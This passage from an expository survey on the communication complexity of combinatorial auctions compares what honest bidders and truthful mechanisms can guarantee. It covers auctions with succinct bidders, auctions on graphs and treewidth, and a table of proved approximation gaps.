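The three-bidder result extends to auctions with up to O(log m) bidders. Honest bidders can still reach a 1/2-approximation by trying every set of winners among the single-minded bidders and dividing the remaining items among the others. With more bidders, there are too many sets to try.

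Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, determined the best guarantee for honest bidders in that case. They call bidders *succinct* if they can describe their whole valuation in polynomially many bits, as single-minded bidders can. When many succinct bidders join many subadditive ones, the best guarantee falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the succinct bidders can report their valuations in full. With XOS bidders in place of subadditive ones, it falls from 63% to 50%.

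In the hard instance for XOS bidders, the items form a grid. Each row belongs to one XOS bidder, and each column belongs to one single-minded bidder, who wants every item in it. Each XOS bidder has a long list of sets, each containing 5% of the columns, and gets full value from receiving the items in its row that lie in any one of these sets. Suppose the XOS bidders can get a total value of 1, and so can the single-minded bidders. If one set is on every XOS bidder's list, giving those columns to the XOS bidders and the rest to the single-minded bidders yields welfare of 1.95. But finding the shared set takes exponential communication. If the XOS bidders use different sets, they take items from many more columns, which leaves few whole columns for the single-minded bidders and keeps welfare close to 1.

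For subadditive bidders, a simple protocol achieves 1/3 of the optimal welfare. It either gives the succinct bidders their best allocation or gives the other bidders an allocation worth half of their best, whichever is worth more. Since 1/3 is below the 36.6% limit for truthful auctions, that limit no longer proves a gap when there are many bidders. Truthful auctions may still do worse than protocols with honest bidders in this case, but proving it would require a lower limit.

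### Auctions without a gap

In some auctions, requiring truthfulness does not increase the communication needed, even though the bidders have complicated values. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, study auctions in which only two bidders can use each item. For example, the bidders could be towns, and each item could be a license to run a bus line on the road between two towns. Only one of those two towns can receive the license.

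If the roads form a tree, with no loops, a truthful auction can reach full welfare with polynomial communication, even for general valuations. The protocol uses one town as the root. Starting from the outermost towns, each town tells the next one toward the root how much welfare its branch can reach with the license for the road between them, and how much without it. A town with 30 roads may have to compare about a billion bundles, but it sends only these two numbers. The root can then compute the best total, and further runs of the same protocol give the VCG payments.

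The idea extends to networks that are close to trees. *Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree, and a tree with at least one road has treewidth 1. If the treewidth is k, one can color the towns with k + 1 colors so that the roads between towns of any two colors form no loops. For each pair of colors, the auction finds the best allocation among the towns with those colors, then chooses the best of these allocations. This is another case of VCG on a restricted list. On average, the towns in a pair of colors account for 2/(k + 1) of the best welfare, so the auction guarantees at least that fraction.

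For general valuations on arbitrary networks, selling everything as one bundle loses a factor of n, and honest bidders cannot do much better with polynomial communication. For subadditive bidders, a truthful auction guarantees 1/2 of the optimal welfare on any network, which is also the best possible guarantee when bidders are honest. For XOS bidders, the best known truthful auction guarantees 1/2, and it is open whether one can match the 3/4 achievable with honest bidders.

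### Between the proved gaps and the suspected ones

The proved gaps are all constant factors, and they concern small numbers of bidders.

| Bidders | Honest | Truthful sale as one bundle | Proved limit for deterministic truthful auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, XOS | 3/4 | 1/2 | 74.6% |
| Two, XOS or single-minded | 3/4 | 1/2 | 61.8% |
| Three, subadditive or single-minded | 1/2 | 1/3 | 36.6% |

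For many XOS bidders, the best known deterministic truthful auctions lose a factor of about √(m/log m), but nobody has ruled out one that guarantees 63% of the optimal welfare, as is possible with honest bidders. The same is true for submodular and subadditive bidders, with their own guarantees in place of 63%. For general valuations, the best possible factor is only known to lie between √m and m/log m. Qiu points out that a deterministic truthful mechanism can't improve on m/log m if it is also dominant-strategy truthful, VCG-based, computable in polynomial time or limited to asking for the values of particular bundles.

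A large gap does exist when running time is limited instead of communication. Assadi and colleagues report that a fast algorithm guarantees 63% of the optimal welfare when submodular bidders are honest, while fast truthful mechanisms, even randomized ones, must lose a factor of nearly √m under a standard assumption in complexity theory. But the running time in these results includes the time a bidder needs to find their favorite bundle at given prices, which can be a hard problem. Posted-price mechanisms leave that work to the bidders, who can then name the bundle in m bits, so the gap in running time does not imply one in communication.

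Posted prices also limit the ways to prove a large gap for deterministic auctions with XOS bidders. Rubinstein and Singla's mechanism is a random choice among deterministic truthful auctions. For any fixed probability distribution over the bidders' valuations, at least one of these auctions must do at least as well on average as the random choice, losing a factor of only O(log log m). So no one can prove, using a single distribution of hard cases, that all deterministic truthful auctions lose a factor of √m on average. A proof would have to choose hard cases separately for each auction, or show that every auction fails badly on rare cases that barely affect its average.
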